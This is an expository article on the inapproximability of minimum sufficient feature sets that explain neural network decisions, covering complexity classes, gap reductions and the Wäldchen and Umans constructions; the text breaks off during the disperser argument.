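# Inapproximability of Minimum Explanation Size for Neural Network Classifiers

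## Smallest sufficient feature sets and what approximating them means

A sufficient set for a classifier's decision on an input is a set of features whose values in that input guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Such sets are a common way to explain individual decisions of a machine-learning model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that screens submissions with a classifier. The classifier rejects any paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, so length and font size together are a sufficient set for the rejection of such a paper.

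The idea comes from logic, where a partial assignment that forces a formula to be true is an implicant of the formula. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) treated classifiers as Boolean functions and defined "sufficient reasons" for their decisions, which other papers call abductive explanations. Every input has at least one sufficient set, the set of all its features, but that set explains nothing. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls it a well-established principle that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, so much of the theory concerns the smallest sufficient set. For neural networks, finding that set is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Researchers have proved that even finding a set reasonably close to the smallest is intractable, though that result needs a more careful statement.

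### Worst-case, probabilistic and baseline sufficiency

Let f be a classifier with n input features and x the input whose decision f(x) needs explaining. For a set S of features and any other input z, write (x_S; z) for the mixed input that agrees with x on the features in S and with z on all the rest. Definitions of sufficiency differ in which inputs z they cover. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the literature into three groups, which correspond to these definitions:

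- S is worst-case sufficient if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z.
- S is δ-sufficient if f(x_S; z) = f(x) with probability at least δ when the features outside S take random values.
- S is baseline-sufficient if f(x_S; b) = f(x) for one fixed reference input b, such as a text in which a mask token replaces every word.

Some authors restrict the worst case to inputs z within a small distance of x, which suits images and other continuous data. Whether a set is δ-sufficient depends on the input distribution. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use independent fair coin flips for binary features, and the examples below do the same.

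A function of three binary features, f = (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3, is enough to distinguish the definitions at the input (1,1,0). The output is 1 because x1 and x2 are both 1 and also because x3 is 0, and either condition alone is sufficient. The table uses (0,1,1), where f is 0, as the baseline.

| Features held | Completions that keep output 1 | Worst-case sufficient | Baseline-sufficient for (0,1,1) |
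|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | no | no |
| {1} | 3 of 4 | no | yes |
| {2} | 3 of 4 | no | no |
| {3} | 4 of 4 | yes | yes |
| {1,2} | 2 of 2 | yes | yes |

Every set not in the table contains feature 3 and is sufficient in all three senses. The set {1} is 0.75-sufficient because, with x1 held at 1, only the completion (1,0,1) gives output 0. Features 1 and 2 play the same role in f, but the chosen baseline makes {1} baseline-sufficient and {2} not. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, even the empty set would be baseline-sufficient, since f(0,0,0) is 1. A worst-case sufficient set is δ-sufficient for every δ and baseline-sufficient for every baseline, so the smallest set under either weaker definition is never larger than the smallest worst-case sufficient set. Wäldchen and colleagues give two main reasons to relax the worst case: practical explanation methods already evaluate features by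 randomly sampling the others, and worst-case sufficient sets are often needlessly large. In image classification, changing a small patch can often flip the decision, in which case a worst-case sufficient set has to cover large parts of the image regardless of the object's size.

### Minimum and subset-minimal sets

"Smallest" has two meanings in this literature. A minimum sufficient set has the fewest features of all sufficient sets. A subset-minimal sufficient set stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed. In the example, {3} is the minimum worst-case sufficient set. The set {1,2} is twice as large but still subset-minimal, because removing feature 1 allows the completion (0,1,1) and removing feature 2 allows (1,0,1), both of which give output 0.

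Every minimum set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the minimum. The example shows this when its conjunction is lengthened to f = (x1 AND … AND x_{n−1}) OR NOT x_n. At the input where the first n−1 features are 1 and the last is 0, the minimum set is still {n}, but the first n−1 features also form a subset-minimal set. A procedure that removes features one at a time until it can remove no more may end at either set, depending on the order in which it tries the features.

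For worst-case sufficiency, such a procedure can at least stop once no single feature can be removed. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be either. With δ-sufficiency, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. For example, the original three-feature function again outputs 1 at (0,1,0). With no features held, 5 of 8 completions give 1. With x1 held at 0, only the completions with x3 = 0 give 1, which is half of them, so holding x1 lowers the probability from 0.625 to 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which holding the dog's pixels makes the answer "cat" less secure.

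### Why results about circuits apply to networks

Most hardness proofs in this area start from Boolean formulas or circuits, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. They carry over to neural networks because a network can compute each gate. The usual unit in these proofs is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs relu(t) = max(0, t) for a weighted sum t of its inputs. On inputs that are 0 or 1:

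- NOT a = relu(1 − a)
- a AND b = relu(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = 1 − relu(1 − a − b)

The formula for OR follows from the other two, since "a or b" means "not both false". Put together, they turn the running example into a network with three ReLU units, which Wäldchen and colleagues draw next to the corresponding circuit:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − relu(1 − x3)).

At (1,1,0) both inner units output 1, the outer unit receives −1 and outputs 0, and f is 1. At (1,0,1) both inner units output 0, the outer unit outputs 1, and f is 0.

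Barceló and colleagues prove the general statement. They replace each gate of the circuit with ReLU units, add units that copy values so that connections run only between neighbouring layers, and place a threshold at the output. The conversion takes time polynomial in the circuit's size. The resulting network has the same features and computes the same function as the circuit, so it has the same sufficient sets. A fast method for finding small sufficient sets in networks would therefore also work for circuits, so if no such method exists for circuits, none exists for networks in general. The lower bounds of Barceló and colleagues already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so limiting depth does not remove the difficulty.

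Neural networks in practice usually take real-valued inputs, and a set that is sufficient against all binary completions could fail against one that sets a feature to 0.3. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prevent this by adding units that compute | |x_i − ½| − ½ | for each feature x_i, which is zero when x_i is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. They wire the output so that any positive value forces the original decision. Non-binary completions then never flip the decision, so the sufficient sets are the same as in the binary problem.

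### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions, so we replace the search for a minimum set with the question of whether, given f, x and a number k, there is a sufficient set with at most k features. Finding a minimum set answers this question for every k, so it is at least as hard as answering the question. The relevant complexity classes correspond to natural questions about a network.

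P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in time polynomial in the instance size. "Is S baseline-sufficient?" is in P because running the network once on (x_S; b) answers it.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that is quick to check. The standard example is SAT, the question of whether a given formula has an assignment that makes it true. The question of whether there is a baseline-sufficient set with at most k features is also in NP, with the set itself as the certificate.

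In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short certificate. Deciding whether S is worst-case sufficient is in coNP, because a single completion that flips the decision proves that S is not sufficient.

Σ₂ᵖ (Sigma-2-P) contains questions of the form "is there … such that for all …", such as "is there a set of at most k features such that every completion keeps the decision?" Even if we could instantly answer the coNP question of whether a given set is sufficient, we would still have to choose among the candidate sets, and 100 features have about 17 trillion subsets of size 10.

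NP^PP replaces "for all" with a count. PP is the class of majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP adds a search, such as whether there is a set of at most k features for which at least a fraction δ of the completions keep the decision.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time without changing the answer. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe, but no one has proved, that P is smaller than NP and that NP is smaller than both Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP.

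### How hard the exact minimum is

Barceló and colleagues settled the worst-case problem for three families of models with binary features: perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum to a threshold; decision trees, which test one feature at a time; and multilayer perceptrons, which are standard feed-forward networks, here with ReLU units.

| Model | Is this set worst-case sufficient? | Is there a worst-case sufficient set with at most k features? |
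|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Ranking the features by weight is enough to find a smallest sufficient set for a perceptron. For decision trees, checking whether a set is sufficient is easy, but finding a smallest one can be hard. The proof reduces from the problem of choosing at most k vertices in a directed acyclic graph so that every other vertex has an incoming edge from a chosen one. Barceló and colleagues build a tree with one feature per vertex, in which a set of features is sufficient exactly when the corresponding vertices solve the graph problem. For multilayer perceptrons, both checking a set and finding a smallest one are hard, since checking means proving that no completion changes the decision.

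The proof for multilayer perceptrons starts from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem called Shortest Implicant Core. Given a number k and an OR of several terms, each an AND of variables or negated variables, the problem is to decide whether some k or fewer literals from the last term are enough to make the whole formula true. Turning the formula directly into a network fails because a small sufficient set might use variables that do not occur in the last term. Barceló and colleagues therefore make k+1 copies of every such variable, write the formula once with each copy, and join the k+1 versions with AND. A set of at most k features must miss all the copied variables of at least one version. In that version the set fixes only variables from the last term, so if the set is sufficient, those variables alone must make the formula true. The network therefore has a sufficient set of at most k features exactly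 when the answer to the original problem is yes.

Finding the exact minimum is also intractable under the other two definitions of sufficiency. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the δ-sufficient version is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits, for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that the baseline version is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even though checking whether a given set is sufficient takes only one run of the network.

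### The approximation factor

A user may not need the exact minimum. An algorithm has approximation factor c if, for every network and every input, it returns a sufficient set with at most c times as many features as a minimum set. In the lengthened example above, a procedure that guarantees only subset-minimality can return n−1 features when one is enough, so its factor is at least n−1.

A factor of n is trivial to achieve by returning all n features, since a minimum set is assumed to have at least one feature. A useful guarantee must be well below n. For δ-sufficient sets with δ strictly between 0 and 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP.

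The theorem rules out even very weak guarantees when n is large. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, the factor n^0.9 is about 3,981. An algorithm with that guarantee could return 7,962 features when the minimum set has two, and all 10,000 when it has three. This example only illustrates the scale, because the theorem concerns growth with n rather than any single size. The theorem leaves open factors such as n / log n, which improve on returning every feature by less than any fixed power of n.

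### How a gap reduction works

An ordinary hardness proof does not exclude approximation. It may produce instances in which the minimum is 50 features for "yes" and 51 for "no", and an algorithm that is off by 10 percent cannot tell them apart. To exclude a factor c, the proof needs a gap reduction. This is a polynomial-time translation of a hard yes/no problem into pairs of a network and an input, with two numbers k and m such that

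- if the answer is yes, some sufficient set has at most k features;
- if the answer is no, every sufficient set has at least m features;
- m is larger than c · k.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm had approximation factor c. On a "yes" instance, it would return at most c · k features, which is fewer than m. On a "no" instance, it would return at least m, because no smaller sufficient set exists. Comparing the size of its output with m would therefore answer the original question. For instance, with k = 10 and m = 1,000, an algorithm with factor 50 would return at most 500 features on a "yes" instance and at least 1,000 on a "no" instance. If the original problem is SAT, such an algorithm would imply P = NP. The argument uses only the size of the returned set, so it also applies to algorithms that only estimate the minimum size to within a factor c.

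The running example has the structure of such a construction. Its output stays at 1 for either of two reasons, one that takes a single feature and one that takes two. Wäldchen and colleagues build their hard instances similarly, as an OR of two parts. The first part offers a small sufficient set only if a given formula is satisfiable. The second is an AND of many extra features, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, a sufficient set must contain almost all of them. The number of extra features can be any polynomial in the size of the formula. By making it large enough, they bring m close to the total number of features n while keeping k below any chosen small power of n, so that m/k exceeds n^(1−ε).

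## Sets that fix the decision with high probability

The study of minimum δ-sufficient sets grew out of an analogy with data compression. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treated a set of features as a compressed description of the input and asked how much the classifier's score changes when random values replace everything outside the set. Their measure is the expected distortion

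D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ],

where y agrees with x on S and takes random values elsewhere. The explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays within a chosen limit. When f outputs only 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 if the decision flips and 0 if it does not, so D(S) is half the probability of a flip. A set is then δ-sufficient exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) later extended the approach to any differentiable model, with experiments on images, audio and simulations of urban environments.

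In a companion preprint, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, the same group (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proved that the problem is NP^PP-complete for thresholds δ of at least one half. Their 2021 journal article covers every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Both versions contain the inapproximability theorem.

### The exact problem

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP^PP-hard by reducing E-MAJ-SAT, the standard complete problem for the class, to a question about δ-sufficient sets. In E-MAJ-SAT, the task is to decide, given a formula φ and a number k, whether some assignment to the first k variables makes φ true for more than half of the assignments to the others.

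The main obstacle is that an explanation can only hold a feature at its value in x or leave it random, so it cannot assign values. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the first k variables a twin, and choose x so that the original is 0 and the twin is 1. If every twin agrees with its original, the new function outputs the value of φ. If any pair disagrees, the function flips that value with probability one half, so the output is 1 with probability exactly one half. A pair can agree only on 0 if its original is held, and only on 1 if its twin is held, so choosing which member of each pair to hold amounts to choosing an assignment to the k variables. Because disagreeing pairs leave the probability at one half, the overall probability exceeds one half only if φ is true for most of the completions in which all pairs agree.

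A set of k features might also include some from outside the part of the input meant for the choice. To limit this, the construction adds a condition for each feature in that part. The condition is guaranteed to hold if the set contains either the feature or a spare partner, and otherwise it fails with probability ¼. Three conditions without this guarantee would lower the probability to (¾)³, about 0.42, so at most two of the k features can be used for anything else. Two are too few to fix any remaining variable, because each is the exclusive-or of three bits and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless the set contains all three.

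The last step moves the threshold from one half to δ. Combining the function with an independent random event by OR raises the probability that it is true, and combining them by AND lowers it. With d variables, the probability that φ is true is a multiple of 2^(−d), so the event's probability must be set to about that precision. Wäldchen and colleagues build such an event from extra bits, whose number grows as d².

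### A tolerance in the probability

The proof of NP^PP-completeness depends on telling a probability just above the threshold from one just below it. In practice, someone who asks for 90 percent certainty would hardly object to 89.99 percent. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a probability gap γ, between 0 and δ, and ask only for a distinction between two cases:

- some set of at most k features is δ-sufficient;
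- no set of at most k features is even (δ − γ)-sufficient.

If neither holds, any answer is acceptable.

With this tolerance, sampling can check a candidate set. The procedure draws N = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉ random completions, runs the network on each, and accepts the set if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them keep the decision. The answer is wrong only if the sampled fraction differs from the true probability by at least γ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent samples is far from its expected value, limits the chance of this to exp(−Nγ²/2) ≤ 1/3.

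| Probability gap γ | Random completions per check |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 21,973 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the number of features. Sampling more completions quickly reduces the error. For γ = 0.4, 173 completions bring it below one in a million.

BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3, so the tolerance lowers the problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP. Most complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would make NP^BPP no larger than NP. The search for a minimum set remains hard. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that even an oracle that returned exact probabilities would not necessarily make such a set easy to find, because there may be no better method than going through the sets of each size.

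A small change in the required probability can also change the minimum size greatly, so a tolerance in the probability cannot replace a tolerance in the size. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with 1,000 binary features. One feature has weight 1,000, the rest have weight 1, and the classifier outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 1,250. For the all-ones input, a worst-case sufficient set must contain the heavy feature and at least 250 others. The heavy feature alone is 0.999999-sufficient, since about half of the other 999 features will be 1 in a random completion and only 250 need to be. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two thresholds, however close, the minimum sizes can differ by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

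### The theorem and its construction

The theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues rules out a factor of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP, even if the algorithm may use the tolerance, for every gap γ with 0 ≤ γ < δ. The algorithm's target can then be any size k such that some set of size k is (δ − γ)-sufficient and no smaller set is δ-sufficient. Setting γ = 0 removes the tolerance, and Macdonald and colleagues prove this case separately with a simpler version of the same argument.

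The proof is a gap reduction from SAT. It starts with a formula φ in d variables a₁, …, a_d and replaces each variable by an AND of q new bits, which we can call its block. It then joins the resulting formula by OR to an AND of M further bits, the padding:

f = φ(AND of block 1, …, AND of block d) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_M).

The features of f are the dq block bits and the M padding bits, and the input x sets all of them to 1. The padding bits alone make f(x) = 1, so the decision being explained is 1 whether or not φ is satisfiable.

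The blocks let a choice of features act as an assignment, with each variable equal to the AND of the q bits in its block. If a set fixes all q bits of a block, they are all 1, so the variable is 1. If it leaves the block free, the bits are independent and uniformly random, so the variable is 1 with probability 2^(−q) and almost certainly 0. Each variable needs a whole block because a single free bit would be 0 only half of the time.

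Two formulas fix the lengths. The block length is q = ⌈log₂(d/(1−δ))⌉, and the padding has M = m + p bits, with p = ⌊log₂(1/(δ−γ))⌋ + 1. The number m is free as long as it is at least dq and grows only polynomially with d. For a formula with d = 10 variables, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4, we get:

- q = ⌈log₂ 100⌉ = 7, so the blocks contain 70 bits;
- p = ⌊log₂ 2⌋ + 1 = 2;
- with m = 10,000, there are 10,002 padding bits and n = 10,072 features in all.

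### From satisfiability to set size

If φ is satisfiable, we can fix the blocks of the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment and leave everything else free. This fixes at most 70 features. The formula receives the intended assignment unless some free block consists entirely of ones. Each free block does so with probability 1/128, and there are at most ten, so the probability that any of them does is at most 10/128, or about 0.078. The decision therefore stays at 1 with probability at least 0.92, and the set of fixed features is 0.9-sufficient.

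Now suppose φ is unsatisfiable. The left side of the OR is 0 for every completion, so the output is 1 only when all 10,002 padding bits are 1. A set of at most 10,000 features leaves at least two padding bits free, and the free padding bits are all 1 with probability at most ¼. This is below δ − γ = 0.5, so the set is not even 0.5-sufficient. A 0.5-sufficient set must contain at least 10,001 padding bits, and a 0.9-sufficient set must contain all 10,002.

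The table below gives the probability that the output stays at 1 for several sets. In the satisfiable case, we assume that the only satisfying assignment sets a₁, a₂ and a₃ to 1 and the other seven variables to 0.

| Features held | Size of set | φ satisfiable | φ unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks 1 to 3 | 21 | 0.947 | almost 0 |
| blocks 1 to 4 | 28 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 padding bits | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
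| 10,001 padding bits | 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all padding bits | 10,002 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm with factor √n would reveal whether φ is satisfiable. If φ is satisfiable, the minimum is at most 70, so the algorithm reports at most 70 · √10,072 features, about 7,025; otherwise it reports more than 10,000. This formula has only ten variables, so we could simply check all 1,024 assignments, but the same construction works for formulas of any size. A polynomial-time algorithm with factor √n would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

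Other factors require a different amount of padding. Let k = dq be the number of block bits. The comparison works whenever k · n^(1−ε) is less than m, with n = k + m + p. Because n^(1−ε) is at most k^(1−ε) + m^(1−ε) + p^(1−ε), it is enough that

- m^ε > 2k, which makes k · m^(1−ε) less than m/2;
- m ≥ 2k(k^(1−ε) + p^(1−ε)), which keeps the other two terms within m/2.

Both conditions hold for an m that is polynomial in d, since ε is a constant. At ε = ½, the general formula of Wäldchen and colleagues gives m = 19,601 for the ten-variable example, though the 10,000 used above is enough.

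The padding grows very quickly as ε shrinks because of the exponent 1/ε. To exclude a factor of n^0.9 with the same ten-variable formula, m would have to exceed 70^10, or about 2.8 × 10^18. This growth limits what the construction implies for a network of a given size. With 150,000 features and a formula of 300 variables, the blocks take up 3,600 bits at δ = 0.9. The remaining input allows a gap factor of only about 40, compared with about 387 for √150,000.

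Wäldchen and colleagues note that networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the hard instances. They conclude that getting around the theorem would require subtler restrictions on networks and inputs, based on the structure of the training data, and that this structure is not yet well enough understood. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues state the inapproximability result directly for ReLU networks, with the same factor of n^(1−ε).

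### Why the tolerance does not help

The tolerance removes borderline probabilities, but the construction's hardness does not depend on them. If φ is satisfiable, the small set in the example keeps the decision with probability at least 0.92. If φ is unsatisfiable, no set of up to 10,000 features keeps it with probability above 0.25. A few dozen random completions are enough to tell these probabilities apart for any candidate set. However, sampling gives no general method for finding a good set, because choosing which blocks to hold is the same as finding a satisfying assignment.

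Even an extreme tolerance requires little change to the proof. Suppose we require a probability of 0.99 in the satisfiable case and only 0.01 in the unsatisfiable case, so that γ = 0.98. With ten variables, q rises from 7 to 10, so the small sets have at most 100 features instead of 70, and p rises from 2 to 7, which adds five bits of padding.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, which proves the same hardness for decision trees under a slightly stronger assumption, restates the result in a form that combines both kinds of gap. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish circuits for which

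- some (1 − ε)-sufficient set has at most n^ε features

from circuits for which

- no ε-sufficient set has fewer than n − n^ε features.

In the second case, even a set that keeps the decision with only a small probability must contain nearly the whole input. Relaxing both the required probability and the allowed size therefore does not make the problem tractable.

### Adding features can undo sufficiency

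In the table above, holding blocks 1 to 3 keeps the decision with probability 0.947. Also holding the seven bits of block 4 lowers this to almost 0, because it sets a₄ to 1 and the only satisfying assignment has a₄ = 0. The probability falls gradually over the first six of these bits, to about 0.48, at which point a₄ is 1 half of the time.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe this non-monotonicity as essential to their proof. If holding more features never lowered the probability, any sufficient set of block bits would remain sufficient after adding all the others. Holding all 70 bits sets every variable to 1. A small sufficient set could then exist only if φ were true with all its variables at 1, and evaluating φ once would show whether it is. The reduction works because leaving a feature free can help preserve the decision, so finding a small sufficient set requires considering which features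 to leave free as well as which to hold.

Non-monotonicity also complicates the simpler goal of finding a subset-minimal set. Consider a function of four binary features that outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and the number of ones among x₁, x₂ and x₃ is anything other than two. At the input (1,1,1,1) the output is 1. Removing any one of the four features lowers the probability of output 1 to 0.5, so if δ is 0.6, a procedure that removes one feature at a time stops immediately and returns the whole input. But {4} alone is 0.6-sufficient, since five of the eight combinations of the other features give output 1. Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove in general that greedy deletion can miss subset-minimal δ-sufficient sets for a single input.

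Minimum δ-sufficient sets can also be unstable. An input with redundant evidence can have several minimum sets. Wäldchen and colleagues note that even when the minimum set is unique, a slight change in δ can replace it with one that shares none of its features. They claim that a good explanation should contain a δ-sufficient set, so that holding its features fixed preserves the decision with high probability, but not that such a set fully explains the decision to a human reader. On that view, the theorem would limit any method that promised a compact explanation with this property for every network, even if the method was not designed to minimise the size of a set.

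### The choice of distribution

Setting the remaining features by independent fair coin flips ignores the strong correlations between the features of a real image or text, so most uniform completions look nothing like the network's training data. Drawing completions from realistic data might seem better.

Wäldchen and colleagues defend the uniform distribution with the example of a faulty boat classifier that recognises water instead of boats. If the completions come from photographs of boats, an image completed around the boat's pixels almost always contains water too, so the decision stays the same and the boat appears to be the reason for it. Uniform completions ignore the correlation between boats and water, so the decision stays the same only if the set includes the water pixels, which exposes the fault.

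This argument is good when the purpose is to find out which features the network itself uses. However, a network's behaviour on random noise may have little to do with its behaviour on inputs it will receive, and a set can fail the uniform test for that reason alone. A distribution fitted to the data is more appropriate for measuring how reliable a decision is among realistic inputs with the same held features.

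The hardness proof also works with biased coins, as long as the free bits are independent and each has a fixed chance of being 0. If every free bit were 1 with probability 0.9, a block would need 44 bits instead of the seven in the example, since 0.9^44 is just under 0.01, and p would rise from 2 to 7. The proof may fail for correlated features, because the value of a free block could then depend on the bits the set fixes elsewhere. Wäldchen and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend to many of the sampling distributions used by Anchors, a method that perturbs the input locally.

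The problem remains hard under empirical distributions, which come from a finite dataset and can preserve its correlations. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks under such distributions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for a single input unless P = NP.

The construction fails at δ = 1, where the formula for q divides by zero. A worst-case sufficient set must preserve the decision for every completion, including those that set all of a block's free bits to 1, and such completions exist however long the block is. Leaving a block free is therefore no longer equivalent to setting its variable to 0.

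## Sets that fix the decision for every completion

Although the block construction of Wäldchen and colleagues fails for worst-case sufficiency, the minimum worst-case sufficient set is still hard to approximate, for two separate reasons. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is hard, and this alone rules out good approximation. Choosing among the candidate sets is also hard, even for an algorithm that can check any set instantly.

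### Checking one set

Barceló and colleagues proved that checking worst-case sufficiency is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with binary features. If 100 features are free, there are about 10^30 completions, and the decision may flip for just one of them.

For real-valued features, it is less obvious that the problem is in coNP, because a completion that flips the decision might need too many digits to serve as a short certificate. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) solves this with a technique from Sälzer and Lange. The certificate records only whether each ReLU unit is active, meaning that its weighted input is positive. Once this pattern is known, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether some completion with that pattern flips the decision. The constraints set each held feature to its value in x and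 require some other class to score higher than the original one. If sufficiency concerns only inputs near x, further constraints keep every free feature within ε of its original value. The certificate takes one bit per unit, but a network with 100 units can have up to 2^100 patterns, so trying them all is impractical.

### A gap from checking alone

A short argument turns the difficulty of checking into a gap reduction. The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula ψ in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs of literals, is true for every assignment. This problem is coNP-complete because ψ is true for every assignment exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

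Let ψ have n variables. Replace each variable by the parity of its own block of m new bits, so that the variable is 1 when an odd number of bits in the block are 1. Then add one more feature w and define

f = w AND ψ(parity of block 1, …, parity of block n).

This function has N = nm + 1 features. In the input, w is 1 and the block bits make ψ true. Such an input is easy to find because ψ is true whenever any one of its terms is true. If every term is contradictory, ψ is never true and the original question is already answered.

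Every sufficient set must contain w, since setting w to 0 makes f equal to 0. If ψ is always true, {w} is sufficient and the minimum size is 1. Suppose instead that some assignment makes ψ false. If a set leaves at least one bit free in every block, its completions can give the blocks any combination of parities, because flipping one bit changes a block's parity. One of these completions therefore produces the assignment that makes ψ false. A sufficient set must contain w and every bit of some block, so it has at least m + 1 features.

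With n = 5 and m = 1,000, there are 5,001 features. Take ψ = x1 OR x2 OR x3 OR x4 OR x5, and an input in which block 1 has odd parity. ψ is false only when all five variables are 0. Fixing w and block 1 rules that out, so the minimum is exactly 1,001. If ψ also contains the term (NOT x1 AND … AND NOT x5), it is always true, and the minimum drops to 1. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 1,000 would return at most 1,000 features in the second case and at least 1,001 in the first, so the number of features returned would reveal whether ψ is always true.

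Longer blocks rule out larger approximation factors. Since N is at most n(m + 1), the gap exceeds N^(1−α) whenever m + 1 > n^((1−α)/α). Setting m = n is enough to rule out a factor of √N. A formula with 100 variables then gives 10,001 features and a minimum size of either 1 or at least 101. Blocks of n^9 bits are enough for a factor of N^0.9, which means 1,953,125 bits per block when n = 5. The block length is polynomial in n for every fixed α > 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of N^(1−α) for worst-case sufficient sets unless P = NP.

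ReLU networks can represent these functions with two hidden layers. If s is the number of ones in a block, its parity is

relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2) − …,

with m units in all. The sum rises and falls by 1 at alternate steps, so it is 0 for even s and 1 for odd s. A second layer computes the terms of ψ, each joined with w, and the output unit checks whether any term is true.

The construction depends on requiring that no completion flips the decision. In the example without the extra term, uniformly random block bits make each variable 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ψ is false in only 1 of 32 cases and {w} is about 0.97-sufficient. Someone who asked for 90 percent certainty could accept {w} after sampling some completions, even though the smallest set that fixes the decision for every completion has 1,001 features.

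### What a perfect verifier changes

A verifier is a procedure that proves whether a set is worst-case sufficient for a network. A verifier that answered immediately and correctly for every network and set would make the parity instances easy, because {w} is the only candidate for a small sufficient set and one call would determine whether it is sufficient. These instances are therefore hard to approximate only because checking {w} is hard.

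With a perfect verifier, greedy deletion can find a subset-minimal set using one call per feature, but that set can still be far larger than the minimum.

A perfect verifier would also be a perfect SAT solver. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, we could take its negation as ψ and check whether {w} is sufficient for w AND ψ. Conversely, a perfect SAT solver could replace the verifier, because whether some completion flips the decision is an NP question. Polynomial-time algorithms with access to a perfect verifier can therefore solve exactly the problems in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given immediate answers to NP questions.

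An algorithm with a SAT solver could use it to search for sets as well as to check them. Whether this would be enough to approximate the minimum set size depends on the problem's hardness for Σ₂ᵖ.

### The hardness of the search

Christopher Umans proved in 1999 that several Σ₂ᵖ minimisation problems are hard to approximate. His basic problem was Shortest Implicant Core, from which Barceló and colleagues later derived their exact result. Its optimisation form is to find the smallest part of a given implicant X of a DNF formula φ that is still an implicant. Dick and Umans (2009) explain in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems* that the original proof ruled out approximation within a factor of n^δ for some constant δ > 0, where n is the size of the instance. Better versions of the proof's main tool, published in 2007, raised the exponent to 1 − ε for any ε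 > 0. This is optimal, since returning all of X achieves a factor of n.

The proof starts from the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment a makes φ(a, b) true for every assignment b. It aims to encode a as a choice of features, so that a small set of features fixes the decision for every completion exactly when such an a exists.

The proof does this with a disperser, a sparse graph in which any large enough group of vertices on one side has neighbours almost everywhere on the other. The vertices on one side are the possible assignments a, and the vertices on the other are positions. The neighbours of an assignment form its code. For example, suppose a has 300 bits and each assignment's code consists of 400 positions chosen at random from 10,000. With overwhelming probability, the codes of any 101 assignments together cover more than 5,000 positions, so a set of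 at most 5,000 positions contains the complete codes of at most 100 assignments. The proof needs an explicit graph with this property because listing random codes for 2^300 assignments is infeasible.

In a simplified version of the argument, a circuit receives a set W of positions and 100 separate copies of the variables b. It makes a list of the assignments whose complete codes lie in W. If there are more than 100 of them, the circuit accepts. Otherwise it pairs each listed assignment with its own copy of b and accepts if φ is true for at least one pair. (To make the list quickly, the circuit builds the assignments one bit at a time, which requires codes for their initial segments too. This costs at most a factor of 300 in the gap, and longer codes make up for it.)

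The question is which sets W the circuit accepts for all values of the copies of b:

- If some assignment a makes φ(a, b) true for every b, then W can be its code. This has 400 positions, and the circuit accepts it whatever values the copies take.
- If there is no such assignment, every listed assignment fails for some b. The copies are separate, so one choice of values can make all the listed assignments fail at once. The circuit then accepts for all values only if W contains more than 100 codes, and so has more than 5,000 positions.

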